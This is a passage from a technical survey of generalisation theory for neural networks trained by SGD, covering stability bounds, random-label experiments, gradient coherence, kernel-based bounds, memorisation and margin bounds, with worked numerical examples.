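The factors from step t₀ to step T multiply to at most about (T/t₀)^(βc), because the sum of 1/t over that range is about ln(T/t₀). Both cases together give

ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(β(n − 1)))·(T/t₀)^(βc).

A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best compromise is

ε ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

With n = 50,000 examples, 50 passes (T = 2.5 million steps) and L = c = 1, the best t₀ for β = 1 is about 2,236. The two terms contribute about 0.045 each, so the bound is 0.09. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous once β passes about 2.3, and at β = 10 it is about 15. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls the non-convex bound much weaker quantitatively than the convex one. Strictly speaking, a ReLU network has no finite β, because the slope of max(t, 0) jumps at zero.

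### Step sizes in the theorem and in practice

Step sizes of c/t are far smaller than those people use in practice. With c = 1, the second pass through 50,000 examples begins with a step size of 0.00002. In the random-label experiments, the Inception network began its second pass with a step size of 0.095. Over 2.5 million steps, the step sizes 1/t add up to about 15, and half of this total comes from the first 1,200 steps, when SGD has seen less than 3% of the examples. A constant step size of 0.01 adds up to 25,000 over the same number of steps.

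With constant steps, the recursion allows the distance to grow by a factor of 1 + αβ at every shared step, or about e^(αβT) in all. For α = 0.01 and β = 1, a single pass of 50,000 steps gives e^500, which is too large for the delay before the differing example is drawn to offset. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain that this factor grows only polynomially with T if the step sizes sum to at most a constant multiple of ln T, which is why the step size is set to c/t. They also trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, and it learned faster and reached better accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with steps proportional to 1/t.

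Hardt and colleagues measured how far the weights of two training runs drift apart when the training sets differ in one example. They removed one example from a training set, made a copy of the remainder in which that example replaced another, and trained on both versions with the same random seed. They recorded the distance between the two sets of weights every 100 steps, for image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for a language model trained on 929,000 words of text. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, and they concluded that "our bounds are pessimistic".

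Other parts of the theory matched the experiments better. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, and the gap tended to rise with the distance between the runs. When SGD processed the replaced example at the start of training, the distance then grew much faster, most clearly on ImageNet. So the mechanism in the proof seems real, but smoothness alone gives a poor estimate of the size of its effect.

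The burn-in argument is also specific to SGD. Gradient descent that uses all the examples at every step uses the differing one from the start, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it on non-convex losses. Yet Neyshabur and colleagues had found in 2014 that such training generalised about as well as SGD on their small networks. The effect of momentum was also an open question, which mattered because the random-label experiments used it. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation. Attia and Koren described instabilities of accelerated gradient descent in 2021, whereas *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that SGD with momentum is stable.

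### Why uniform stability cannot separate real from random labels

Uniform stability requires the inequality to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including randomly labelled ones, so ε does not depend on the training labels. The resulting bound must therefore allow the small Inception network a gap of 0.9 under the 0-or-1 loss, as must any guarantee that ignores the labels.

Training on random labels is unstable. Suppose a network has fitted a dog photograph randomly labelled "airplane". If we replace that photograph with another example and retrain, the new network will label the original photograph "airplane" only about one time in ten, because nothing in the remaining data suggests that label. If the photograph had carried its true label, "dog", the other dog photographs would usually be enough for the new network to get it right. Uniform stability measures only the worse of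 these two cases.

The experiments don't contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. If a network met its conditions with a bound of 0.09, its training loss on random labels would have to stay within 0.09 of its test loss on average, so it could not fit them. The networks in the experiments did fit them, so the theorem could not have given them a small bound. But the experiments do weaken the explanation in the paper's title, because fast training can't be what distinguishes real labels if the same network fits random ones in only a few times as many steps.

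### Stability that depends on the data

One remedy is to average over datasets instead of taking the worst case. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use on-average stability, in which S, the replacement example and the test example z come from the actual data distribution. The proof above still works because it never needed the worst case. Real and random labels give different data distributions, so they can have different values of ε.

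On-average stability is hard to calculate because it is largely the generalisation gap itself. The proof shows that the effect of replacing a training example, when averaged instead of taken at its worst case, equals the expected gap. Bounding it therefore requires knowing something about how SGD behaves on the particular distribution.

Kuzborskij and Lampert obtain such a bound from the starting point of training. For non-convex losses and steps of c/t, they replace the smoothness β, a worst case over all weights and examples, by a quantity γ that depends on three things:

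- the average curvature of the loss at the starting weights
- the expected loss there
- the variance of the gradients.

In this analysis, SGD is more stable if it starts in a flat region with low loss, for example from a network already trained on a related task. The analysis covers at most one pass through the data.

This bound probably does not separate real labels from random ones. A randomly initialised network does little better than guessing, so its expected loss is about the same for both. One version of the bound contains the trained network's expected test loss, which does differ, but that is the quantity the bound is meant to predict. The theorem also covers only one pass over the training data, whereas the networks in the random-label experiments needed several to fit their labels.

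Kuzborskij and Lampert computed stability bounds for a small convolutional network with 18,000 weights, trained on MNIST. They estimated L ≈ 79 and β ≈ 1,692 from the largest values observed during training, and set c = 0.001. Their bound was about ten times tighter than that of Hardt and colleagues. With the same constants and one pass over 50,000 images, the bound of Hardt and colleagues is about 0.07, which is far from vacuous. However, the step sizes over the whole pass add up to only 0.011, about a ninth of the first step size used to train Inception.

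The theorem behind the tighter bound requires c to be at most 1/β, or about 0.0006 here, and also at most 1/(4(2β·ln T)²), which is less than a billionth. The experiment's c exceeds both limits, so the comparison illustrates the formula, but the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound for that network.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) removes a different assumption, the limit L on the slope. It does this by measuring the average change in the weights and relating it to the losses during training. This gives faster rates when the best model has a low loss. The analysis also allows some non-smooth losses, but the overall training objective must still be convex.

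### How much better the analysis could be

To see whether a better proof could improve the bounds, Yikai Zhang, Wenjia Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, looked for examples on which SGD is as unstable as the bounds allow. For smooth convex losses, they found one that matches the bound of Hardt and colleagues up to constants, so ε can grow in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. They also found a matching example for strongly convex losses.

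For non-convex losses with steps of c/t, they could not find an example that matched the upper bound, and realised that the bound was too high. Their improved bound is of order T^a/n^(1+a) when T exceeds n, where a = βc is assumed to be small, and an example matches it. With β = 1, c = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the bound falls from about 0.0002 to 0.00006. Both values are tiny, but the steps add up to only 1.5 over 2.5 million updates, so we can learn little from them about ordinary training.

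Stability is worse with a constant step size. Yikai Zhang and colleagues construct a smooth non-convex function on which ε is at least e^(aT/2)/n², where a is a constant proportional to the step size. Any useful bound for constant step sizes therefore needs an assumption about the loss or the data beyond smoothness.

They give one example of such an assumption, which is that the inputs are well spread out over the directions they span. For linear models with a suitable convex loss, the on-average stability is then of order 1/n regardless of the number of steps, and weight decay of order 1/n⁴ is enough. None of these results comes with a numerical bound for a real network.

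### Convex problems in which stability fails

Even for convex losses, the good behaviour depends on smoothness. Consider the loss |w| and two runs at 0.01 and −0.01. A step of size 0.1 takes them to −0.09 and 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18 although both used the same example. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, removed the smoothness assumption and found that the expected distance after at least one pass can be of order

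α√T + αT/n,

when L and the radius of the allowed set of weights are both 1. The second term is the one from the smooth case. The first is new, and they prove that it is unavoidable when there are enough weights.

The standard step size for one pass is about 1/√n, which makes the new term about 1 and the bound vacuous. A smaller step size, such as n^(−3/2), fixes this by bringing both terms down to 1/√n after n² steps, but for 50,000 examples this means 50,000 passes. The result allows many passes with non-smooth losses, which earlier stability bounds did not, but only in convex problems.

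SGD can reach a low test loss even when its stability bound is vacuous. In a single pass, every gradient comes from a fresh example, so SGD is in effect minimising the test loss directly, and the classical guarantee of order 1/√n holds without smoothness. In *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) constructed a convex problem in which one pass of SGD reaches nearly the best possible test loss, while its training loss stays higher by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows.

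In the construction, each example is a long string of zeros and ones, mostly zeros, and the loss on an example penalises weight on the coordinates where it has a one. At each step, SGD puts some weight on a coordinate where all the earlier examples have ones. SGD doesn't use those examples again, and the later ones have zeros there, so nothing reduces the weight. The final weights therefore give a high loss on the training examples but a low loss on a new example, which almost never has ones in those coordinates.

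Stability and uniform convergence both work by showing that training and test loss are close, so neither can explain the low test loss in this problem. The inequality "test loss ≤ training loss + gap" is still true, but it is useless when the training loss is large. Koren and colleagues also found that the gap shrinks to order 1/√n if SGD draws its examples with replacement and averages its weights in a certain way, even though this version isn't uniformly stable either.

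The construction needs a number of weights exponential in n. It is also the opposite of what happens in large networks, where training error is zero and test error is higher. It does show that SGD can generalise for a reason that no bound on the gap will capture.

That reason lasts for only one pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, asked what happens when SGD simply carries on with the same step size. In the worst case, the expected test loss from the end of the second pass onwards exceeds the best possible by an amount of order

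1/(αT) + α√T.

With α = 1/√n, the excess is small after one pass and can be a constant after two. By then the weights can encode the whole training set, and further steps can move them towards a solution that fits only those examples. For a smooth convex loss with L = 1 and n = 50,000, Hardt and colleagues' bound limits the gap to about 0.018 after two passes at this step size.

Vansover-Hager and colleagues' bad examples need only a few hundred weights per training example, which makes them harder to dismiss than constructions that need exponentially many. The same paper reduces the number of weights required for the one-pass result to roughly a multiple of n. In its account, stability bounds are ineffective during the first pass and become tight after the second. It leaves open what happens during the second pass and whether smooth losses can show similar overfitting. The result concerns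 the worst convex problem, and ordinary networks go through their data many times without this kind of collapse. It gives no numerical bound for those networks, but it shows that neither convexity nor good performance after one pass is enough to explain why they avoid the collapse.

### Whole trajectories and homogeneous networks

Stability bounds normally apply to the weights at a step chosen in advance. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, extended the idea to all the weights that training passes through. Their parameter s measures how closely the trajectory from one dataset can follow the trajectory from a neighbouring one, in terms of the loss. For any J that divides n, the expected largest gap along the trajectory is then at most

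2·(Rademacher complexity of the trajectory on J fresh examples) + 2J·s.

For a single endpoint and J = 1, this reduces to an ordinary stability bound, apart from a factor of 2. For a fixed set of functions, s is 0, and setting J = n gives the usual uniform convergence bound. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, place the work in a series of attempts to bound the gap only over the weights that training visits. Earlier bounds of this type contained a term that nobody can compute in practice, which measures how much information the trajectory carries about the data. Tuci and colleagues replace that term with s. When s shrinks like 1/n, their bounds based on the trajectory's geometry shrink like n^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). Researchers are also still developing information-theoretic bounds as an alternative to stability.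 Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, derives some for plain SGD by adding noise only in the proof.

They also estimated their bound for two real networks, an image classifier and a network for graph-structured data. They trained each to convergence, then for 500 more steps on new data. Across eight settings, the largest gap reached was between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points, while the estimated bound was between 48 and 105 points. Six of the eight estimates were below 100 points and therefore informative, though loose.

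These figures cover only a short period of fine-tuning, with the Adam optimiser instead of plain SGD. Tuci and colleagues estimated s by replacing 50 training examples and checking the losses on 500 held-out points, which they acknowledge makes the estimate optimistic. The definition of s still requires the inequality to hold for all pairs of datasets, so its true value is the same for real and random labels. The estimate could differ between them because it comes from real data, but for the same reason it may be much lower than the value the theorem requires. To prove stability for SGD on non-convex losses, Tuci and colleagues again assume smoothness and step sizes of c/t.

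Ma and colleagues relax the condition on step sizes for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number k multiplies the output by k^H. A ReLU network without thresholds has this property, with H equal to its number of layers, and normalising some of the layers lowers H. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weight vector, so they compare only the directions of the weight vectors from two runs. A step of size α changes the direction as much as a step of size α·‖w‖^(H−2) would if the weights had length 1. For H = 3 and the loss they study, the weights can shrink like 1/√t. Steps of order 1/√t then affect the direction like steps of order 1/t, so the older proof still works, even with several passes over the data. They also replace exact smoothness with an approximate version that suits ReLU units.

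Ma and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training loss never falls below half of the best achievable test loss, with both measured after scaling the weights to length 1. It also assumes that the labels are noisy enough for the best test loss to be above zero. Ma and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary, because without one the generalisation gap could not shrink to zero as n grows. But a network that fits all of its noisy labels violates the assumption about training loss, so the theorem does not cover the networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels. Ma and colleagues give no numerical bound for a trained network.

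## How training on real labels differs from training on random ones, 2017 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues found that a network could reach zero training error on either real or random labels. From 2017 onwards, researchers studied how networks reach it. Much of this work describes the training process, such as which examples a network fits first. Some of it proposes a mechanism for the difference between training on real and random labels. One line of work also gives a guarantee whose value differs between real and random labels, but only for networks far wider than any in use.

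### Common patterns come first

If a network stored its examples one by one, all of them should be about equally hard to fit. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested this by training a perceptron for a single pass through the data from 100 random starting points and recording how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network classified many examples correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When noise replaced the images, error rates differed between examples no more than chance would predict. They did differ by more than chance for real images with random labels, so the network must have been using some shared structure even there.

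They also measured how complicated the learned function was, using the critical sample ratio. This is the share of held-out images whose predicted label can change when pixel values shift by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. A high ratio means the boundaries between classes run close to many images. The ratio rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise.

When between 20% and 80% of the training labels were random, accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the critical sample ratio rose sharply. So the network first learned what the true labels had in common and later fitted the false ones, which is why early stopping helps when labels are noisy.

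Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout could lower training accuracy on random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, although Zhang and colleagues had concluded that regularisers do not prevent memorisation. The two results are compatible because Arpit and colleagues tried a wide range of regularisation strengths and looked at how fast networks memorise as well as whether they can.

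These findings describe the order in which networks learn but don't explain it. Arpit and colleagues say that networks learn "simple" patterns first, but they don't define "simple" in a way that would identify such patterns before training. They also say it remains unclear why networks that can fit noise find solutions that generalise.

### Gradients that add up

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed that training favours changes to the weights that help many examples at once, if there are any. Each example has its own gradient, or slope of the loss, and gradient descent moves the weights against the average of these gradients. A weight therefore moves further when many examples push it the same way than when only one does.

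Chatterjee and Piotr Zielinski give a small case in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. The model is linear, with six weights that all start at zero, and there are four training examples with labels 1, −1, −1 and 1. Each example has an input position of its own, which holds its label and is zero for the other examples. In the "real" data set, the sixth position also holds the label of every example. In the "random" one, it is always zero. The first two examples of the real data set are therefore

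(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) with label 1, and (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, −1) with label −1.

On the real data, all four examples push the sixth weight upwards, while only one example pushes each of the first four weights, so the sixth weight moves four times as fast. Training ends when an example's own weight and the sixth weight add up to 1, with the example's own weight at 0.2 and the sixth at 0.8. For a new example with label −1 and input (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, −1), the model predicts −0.8, which has the right sign. On the random data, the first four weights go to 1 and the sixth stays at zero, so the model predicts 0 for a new example.

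The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) would also fit the real data perfectly, but they predict 0 for the new example. Gradient descent does not converge to these weights, because most of the change it makes is to the shared feature's weight.

If we remove one example from the real data and retrain, the sixth weight now moves three times as fast as the others and ends at 0.75, so the prediction for the removed example shrinks only from 1 to 0.75 in size. When we do the same with the random data, the prediction drops from 1 to 0. The same algorithm is fairly stable on the real data and completely unstable on the random data, a difference that uniform stability doesn't measure.

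Chatterjee and Zielinski measure the agreement between gradients, which they call coherence, by

C = n · ‖average gradient‖² / (average of ‖gradient‖²).

C is roughly the number of examples that benefit when a step reduces the loss on one of them, including that example itself. On the real toy data, C starts at 4 × 1.25/2 = 2.5. On the random data it is 4 × 0.25/1 = 1, so a step that reduces the loss on one example benefits only that example. If all n gradients were identical, C would be n.

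Coherent gradients also speed up training, because a small step reduces the loss in proportion to the squared length of the average gradient, which is longer when the gradients agree. Chatterjee tested this on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units and randomising between 0% and 100% of the labels. The network reached 100% training accuracy at every noise level, but more slowly as the noise increased. When only some of the labels were randomised, it fitted the correct labels sooner than the random ones.

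In a larger test, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a 50-layer image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and on a copy with noise in place of the images. They measured C on 50,000 examples. With real images, it peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while the loss was falling. With noise, it usually stayed below 5. The difference was less clear for AlexNet, where C reached about 40 on noise, though its peak on real images was more than twice as high. For noise, C was close to 1 only in the first layer. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that averaging over the whole network hides what matters. They may be right, but they picked out the first layer after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes an earlier paper in which the two called the connection between aligned gradients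 and generalisation "complicated".

Experiments that interfere with the mechanism give better evidence for it. Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the average of the gradients from three small batches with their median, taken separately for each weight. The median tends to discard a large gradient value that appears in only one of the three batches.

| ImageNet training images | Gap with the average, in points | Gap with the median, in points |
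|---|---|---|
| All real | 47.15 | 43.34 |
| Half replaced by noise | 77.13 | 25.90 |

When half the images were noise, ordinary averaging fitted all of them, while the median version learned the real half and almost none of the noise. When all the images were noise, the median version learned nothing. This is good evidence that networks memorise noise through directions that few examples support. But on real images, the median version still fitted nearly the whole training set, and most of the generalisation gap remained. Either the median failed to remove the weak directions that matter for real images, or something else causes much of that gap.

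Chatterjee and Zielinski also prove a generalisation bound by comparing two training runs, as Hardt and colleagues did. Coherence enters the bound through a factor of √(2(1 − C/n)) at each step. With C = 40 and n = 50,000, this factor is 1.4136, compared with 1.4142 for C = 0. The coherence they measured therefore barely changes the bound, which they describe as extremely loose.

Chatterjee and Zielinski use coherence to argue that an example is easy because it has much in common with other examples, not because it is simple on its own. They collected 500,000 easy ImageNet examples, which a network learned early, and 500,000 hard ones, which it learned late. A network that had learned the hard examples got only 17% of the easy ones right, whereas a network trained on other easy examples got 71%.

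### A guarantee based on similarities between inputs

For one type of network, we can calculate exactly how much training on one example helps the network fit the others. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) studies a ReLU network with one very wide hidden layer and input vectors of length 1. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, starting from small random weights and using all the examples at every step to minimise the squared error. In such a wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights.

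Let H be the n × n matrix with entries

H_ij = x_i·x_j · (π − arccos(x_i·x_j)) / (2π).

The entry H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on examples i and j. It measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on i also changes the prediction on j. The diagonal entries are all 1/2.

The training labels form a list y, and the network's predictions form a list u. Each step changes u to u − ηH(u − y). Since u starts close to zero, the error y − u after k steps is approximately (I − ηH)ᵏy. An eigenvector of H is a pattern of labels that H only scales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. The part of the error along this eigenvector shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, so the network learns labels along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues quickly and the rest slowly.

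The same matrix gives a bound on test error, in three steps.

1. Put the gradients of the outputs into the columns of a matrix Z, so that H = ZᵀZ. Gradient descent can only move the weights by combinations Zc of these columns. To fit the labels we need ZᵀZc = y, which gives c = H⁻¹y. The squared distance from the starting weights is then cᵀHc = yᵀH⁻¹y.
2. Consider all networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the start. The columns of Z have squared length 1/2, so the Rademacher complexity of this class is about B/√(2n).
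3. For a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term. The training loss is zero, so setting B² = yᵀH⁻¹y limits the test loss, and for labels of ±1 also the test error, to about

√(2yᵀH⁻¹y / n).

Two examples are enough to see the effect of the labels. Suppose the inputs are similar, with x₁·x₂ = 0.9. Then H₁₂ is about 0.385, and

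H = [0.5, 0.385; 0.385, 0.5].

The eigenvalues of H are 0.885, for labels that agree, and 0.115, for labels that differ. With labels (1, 1), yᵀH⁻¹y is 2/0.885 = 2.3. With labels (1, −1), it is 2/0.115 = 17.5, so the weights have to move almost three times as far. At a step size of 0.1, reducing the error to 1% takes about 50 steps in the first case and 400 in the second. With only two examples the bound is vacuous in both cases, but it is correctly larger when similar inputs have different labels.

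Random labels make the bound vacuous at any n. For independent labels of ±1, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ of H. These eigenvalues add up to n/2, so the sum of 1/λ is at least 2n. The quantity under the square root is then at least 4 on average, which makes the bound about 2 or more.

Labels that follow a smooth rule can make yᵀH⁻¹y much smaller. Arora and colleagues prove that if y = β·x for a fixed vector β, then yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9‖β‖², however many examples there are. With ‖β‖ = 10 and n = 10,000, the main term of the generalisation bound is at most 0.42. They prove similar results for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

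Arora and colleagues computed the quantity for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 training images each. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors. As they randomised a larger share of the labels, both the bound and a trained network's test error rose.

This result provides both a mechanism and a generalisation guarantee. The guarantee still uses uniform convergence, but over a class whose size depends on the labels, so the objection to bounds that ignore the labels does not apply. Unlike bounds that use the final weights, it can be calculated before training.

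The proof's weakness is that it requires far wider networks than the experiment used. The theorem on training speed needs the number of hidden units to grow at least as fast as n⁷, which is 10²⁸ for 10,000 examples before counting further factors. The networks in the experiment had 10,000 units. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, that the smallest eigenvalue of H tends to zero as the training set grows, although the theory needs it to stay positive.

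Li and colleagues avoid this condition by assuming that the gradients at the starting weights already separate the two classes by a margin γ. For networks with L layers, they obtain a test loss of order L⁶/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors, which shrinks faster with n than the square-root bound of Arora and colleagues. But the required width is of order L¹⁶/γ⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ units for three layers and γ = 0.1.

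### What random labels still teach a network

A network trained on random labels can still learn facts about images in general. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a standard convolutional network, VGG16, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. When they then trained it on 25,000 other images, it learned faster than a network starting from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Longer training tends to increase the size of the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but the network still learned faster when they scaled its weights back to their original size before the second round of training.

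A theorem about the first layer explains part of this. If the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the initial weights favour no direction, then after training on random labels, the directions along which the weights vary independently match those of the inputs. The reason is symmetry. If the inputs have two coordinates that vary independently, one much more than the other, flipping the sign of either coordinate leaves the distributions of the inputs, initial weights and random labels unchanged. The trained weights must have the same symmetry on average, so their two coordinates are uncorrelated too. The result does not depend on the step size or the rest of the network.

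To test whether this alignment caused the faster learning, Maennel and colleagues set the filters of a network with three convolutional layers using only the statistics of the images, without training on random labels. After 100 steps of training on real labels, the network's test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% for the usual random start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56%, compared with 53%. The gains matched those from copying the three layers from a network that had memorised random labels.

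Training on random labels can also do harm. In some settings it slowed later training, apparently because many ReLU units in the later layers had specialised and stopped responding to new images. In the VGG16 experiments, networks first trained on random labels reached lower final test accuracy on real labels, even when they learned faster.

The theorem supplies a mechanism for the early layers but doesn't guarantee anything about test error. It also cannot explain the difference between real and random labels, because Maennel and colleagues saw the same alignment with both. They suggest this happens because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about the label.

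### Networks that memorise the same labels differently

A network that has memorised random labels still predicts a label for a new image, perhaps by copying the label of the most similar training image. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested whether different networks agree on these predictions. They trained 20 convolutional networks from different starting weights on CIFAR-10 with real labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 with random pixels in place of the images.

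The networks trained on real labels gave similar predictions for new images. Those trained on random labels ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they disagreed more and more as they became more confident. Across different starting weights, the predicted label for a new image was uniformly distributed. If the networks had all copied the label of the nearest training image, using the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed. Gu and Tresp (2019) had similarly concluded in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

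This finding is descriptive, but it is evidence against one mechanism. In the very wide networks that Arora and colleagues studied, predictions on new inputs depend on the training inputs and labels, and hardly at all on the random starting weights. Two such networks with different starting weights would make nearly the same predictions, even after memorising random labels. The convolutional networks that Attri and Guth trained must therefore memorise in some other way.

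Attri and Guth also counted how many times a wide network had to see each example before it reached 95% training accuracy. The count was close to a + b/n, where n is the number of training images. With a fixed batch size and step size, b was about 75,000 for all three kinds of data, while a was 10.3 for real labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. For random labels, the formula gives about 59 passes through 3,125 images and 36 through 50,000. Oddly, the network needed fewer passes to memorise each image when it had more unrelated images to learn.

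Part of this may be explained by the number of weight updates. A pass through more data contains proportionally more updates, so the term b/n corresponds to a fixed number of them, whatever the size of the data set. With batches of 128, it would be about 600. The network may need this many updates before it can fit anything. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism.

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues found that larger data sets needed more training passes, especially when they contained noise. Their perceptrons were of fixed size and may have been closer to the limit of what they could store. Attri and Guth found that larger sets of random labels need wider networks. The required width grew roughly as n^0.4, where n is the number of labels. Because the number of weights grows as the square of the width, the network needs about n^0.8 weights.

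### Why an accurate learner may need to memorise

So far, memorisation has looked like something a good training procedure would avoid. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many real data sets it is necessary for high accuracy. He defines the memorisation of training example i as

P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

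For the dog photograph randomly labelled "airplane", this is about 0.9. Averaged over examples and training sets, memorisation equals the expected generalisation gap.

Feldman observes that a class such as "bird" contains many subgroups, most of them rare. A training set of n examples will include many subgroups exactly once. Some of these single examples are outliers that will probably never recur. Others come from subgroups with a frequency of around 1/n, which will appear in test data about as often as they did in training. The learner can't tell the two kinds apart from one example each. If it ignores them all, it will make avoidable mistakes on the subgroups that recur.

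He turns this into a theorem, which says that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ · (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subgroups and n = 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With ten classes, a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The best possible error in this case is about 15%.

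The theorem gives a lower limit on the error of learners that do not memorise, but it does not guarantee that a learner which memorises will do well. It requires that the label of the single example cannot be inferred from the rest of the data, and that fitting one member of a subgroup improves predictions for the others. Random labels fail the second condition, so memorising them brings no benefit. With a few wrong labels, the argument still holds in a weaker form, as long as the observed label is the one most likely to be correct.

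As evidence, Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of each example. One such method reached 98% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, compared with 92.8%. These methods also add noise, so reduced memorisation may explain only part of the difference.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect directly by estimating how much each training example was memorised and how much its presence changed accuracy on each test example. Besides outliers and wrong labels, networks had memorised examples that significantly improved accuracy on visually similar test images, as Feldman's argument predicts. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare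 features that a network has memorised separately. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports later theorems on the need to memorise single examples, but says it is unclear how far they apply to more typical data sets.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to measure memorisation during ordinary training. They gave every training image a second, random label and added a small output layer trained to predict it from the network's internal features. Only this extra layer learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network trains as usual.

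In an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels. It could not do so from the features of an untrained network, so training on the real labels must have made individual images easier to tell apart. Accuracy was close to zero when the extra layer was applied to the first layer's features, and rose when it was applied to deeper ones. Becker and colleagues treat this accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity. The estimate is useful for describing the features, but it does not provide a generalisation bound because the features depend on the training images.

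Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, until the layer did no better than guessing. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by up to 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty left training accuracy unchanged but lowered test accuracy. They suggest, following Feldman, that memorisation helps when a data set contains too few examples of many of its subgroups, and otherwise mostly adds noise.

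## Bounds based on weight norms and margins, and what they give when measured, 2017 to 2020

The random-label experiments did not rule out bounds computed from the trained weights, such as Bartlett's bound of 1998. In 2017, two groups proved new bounds of this type for deep ReLU networks. Over the next three years, other researchers evaluated such bounds on trained networks.

### Margins and spectral norms

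A classifier with ten classes computes ten scores and picks the class with the highest. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other nine scores. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a large one suggests that small changes to the network would not alter the answer.

Margins mean little by themselves, though. Doubling every weight in a five-layer ReLU network without biases makes its margins 2⁵ = 32 times larger but changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound based on the unnormalised margin would therefore be invalid, since scaling up the weights could make the bound arbitrarily small.

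The 2017 bounds compare the margin with the spectral norms of the layers. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so if two images are a distance of 1 apart, the network's scores for them differ by at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. In the example above, doubling the weights multiplies both this product and the margin by 32, so their ratio stays the same.

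### The two bounds of 2017

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with high probability every network with L layers satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + (B/(γ√n)) · ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_L‖ · D

for every γ above zero, up to constants, logarithmic factors and a small term of order 1/√n. Here B is the largest length of an input vector. One can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more training examples fall short of it.

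The factor D measures how far the weights have moved from reference values Z₁, …, Z_L, for which the starting weights are a natural choice:

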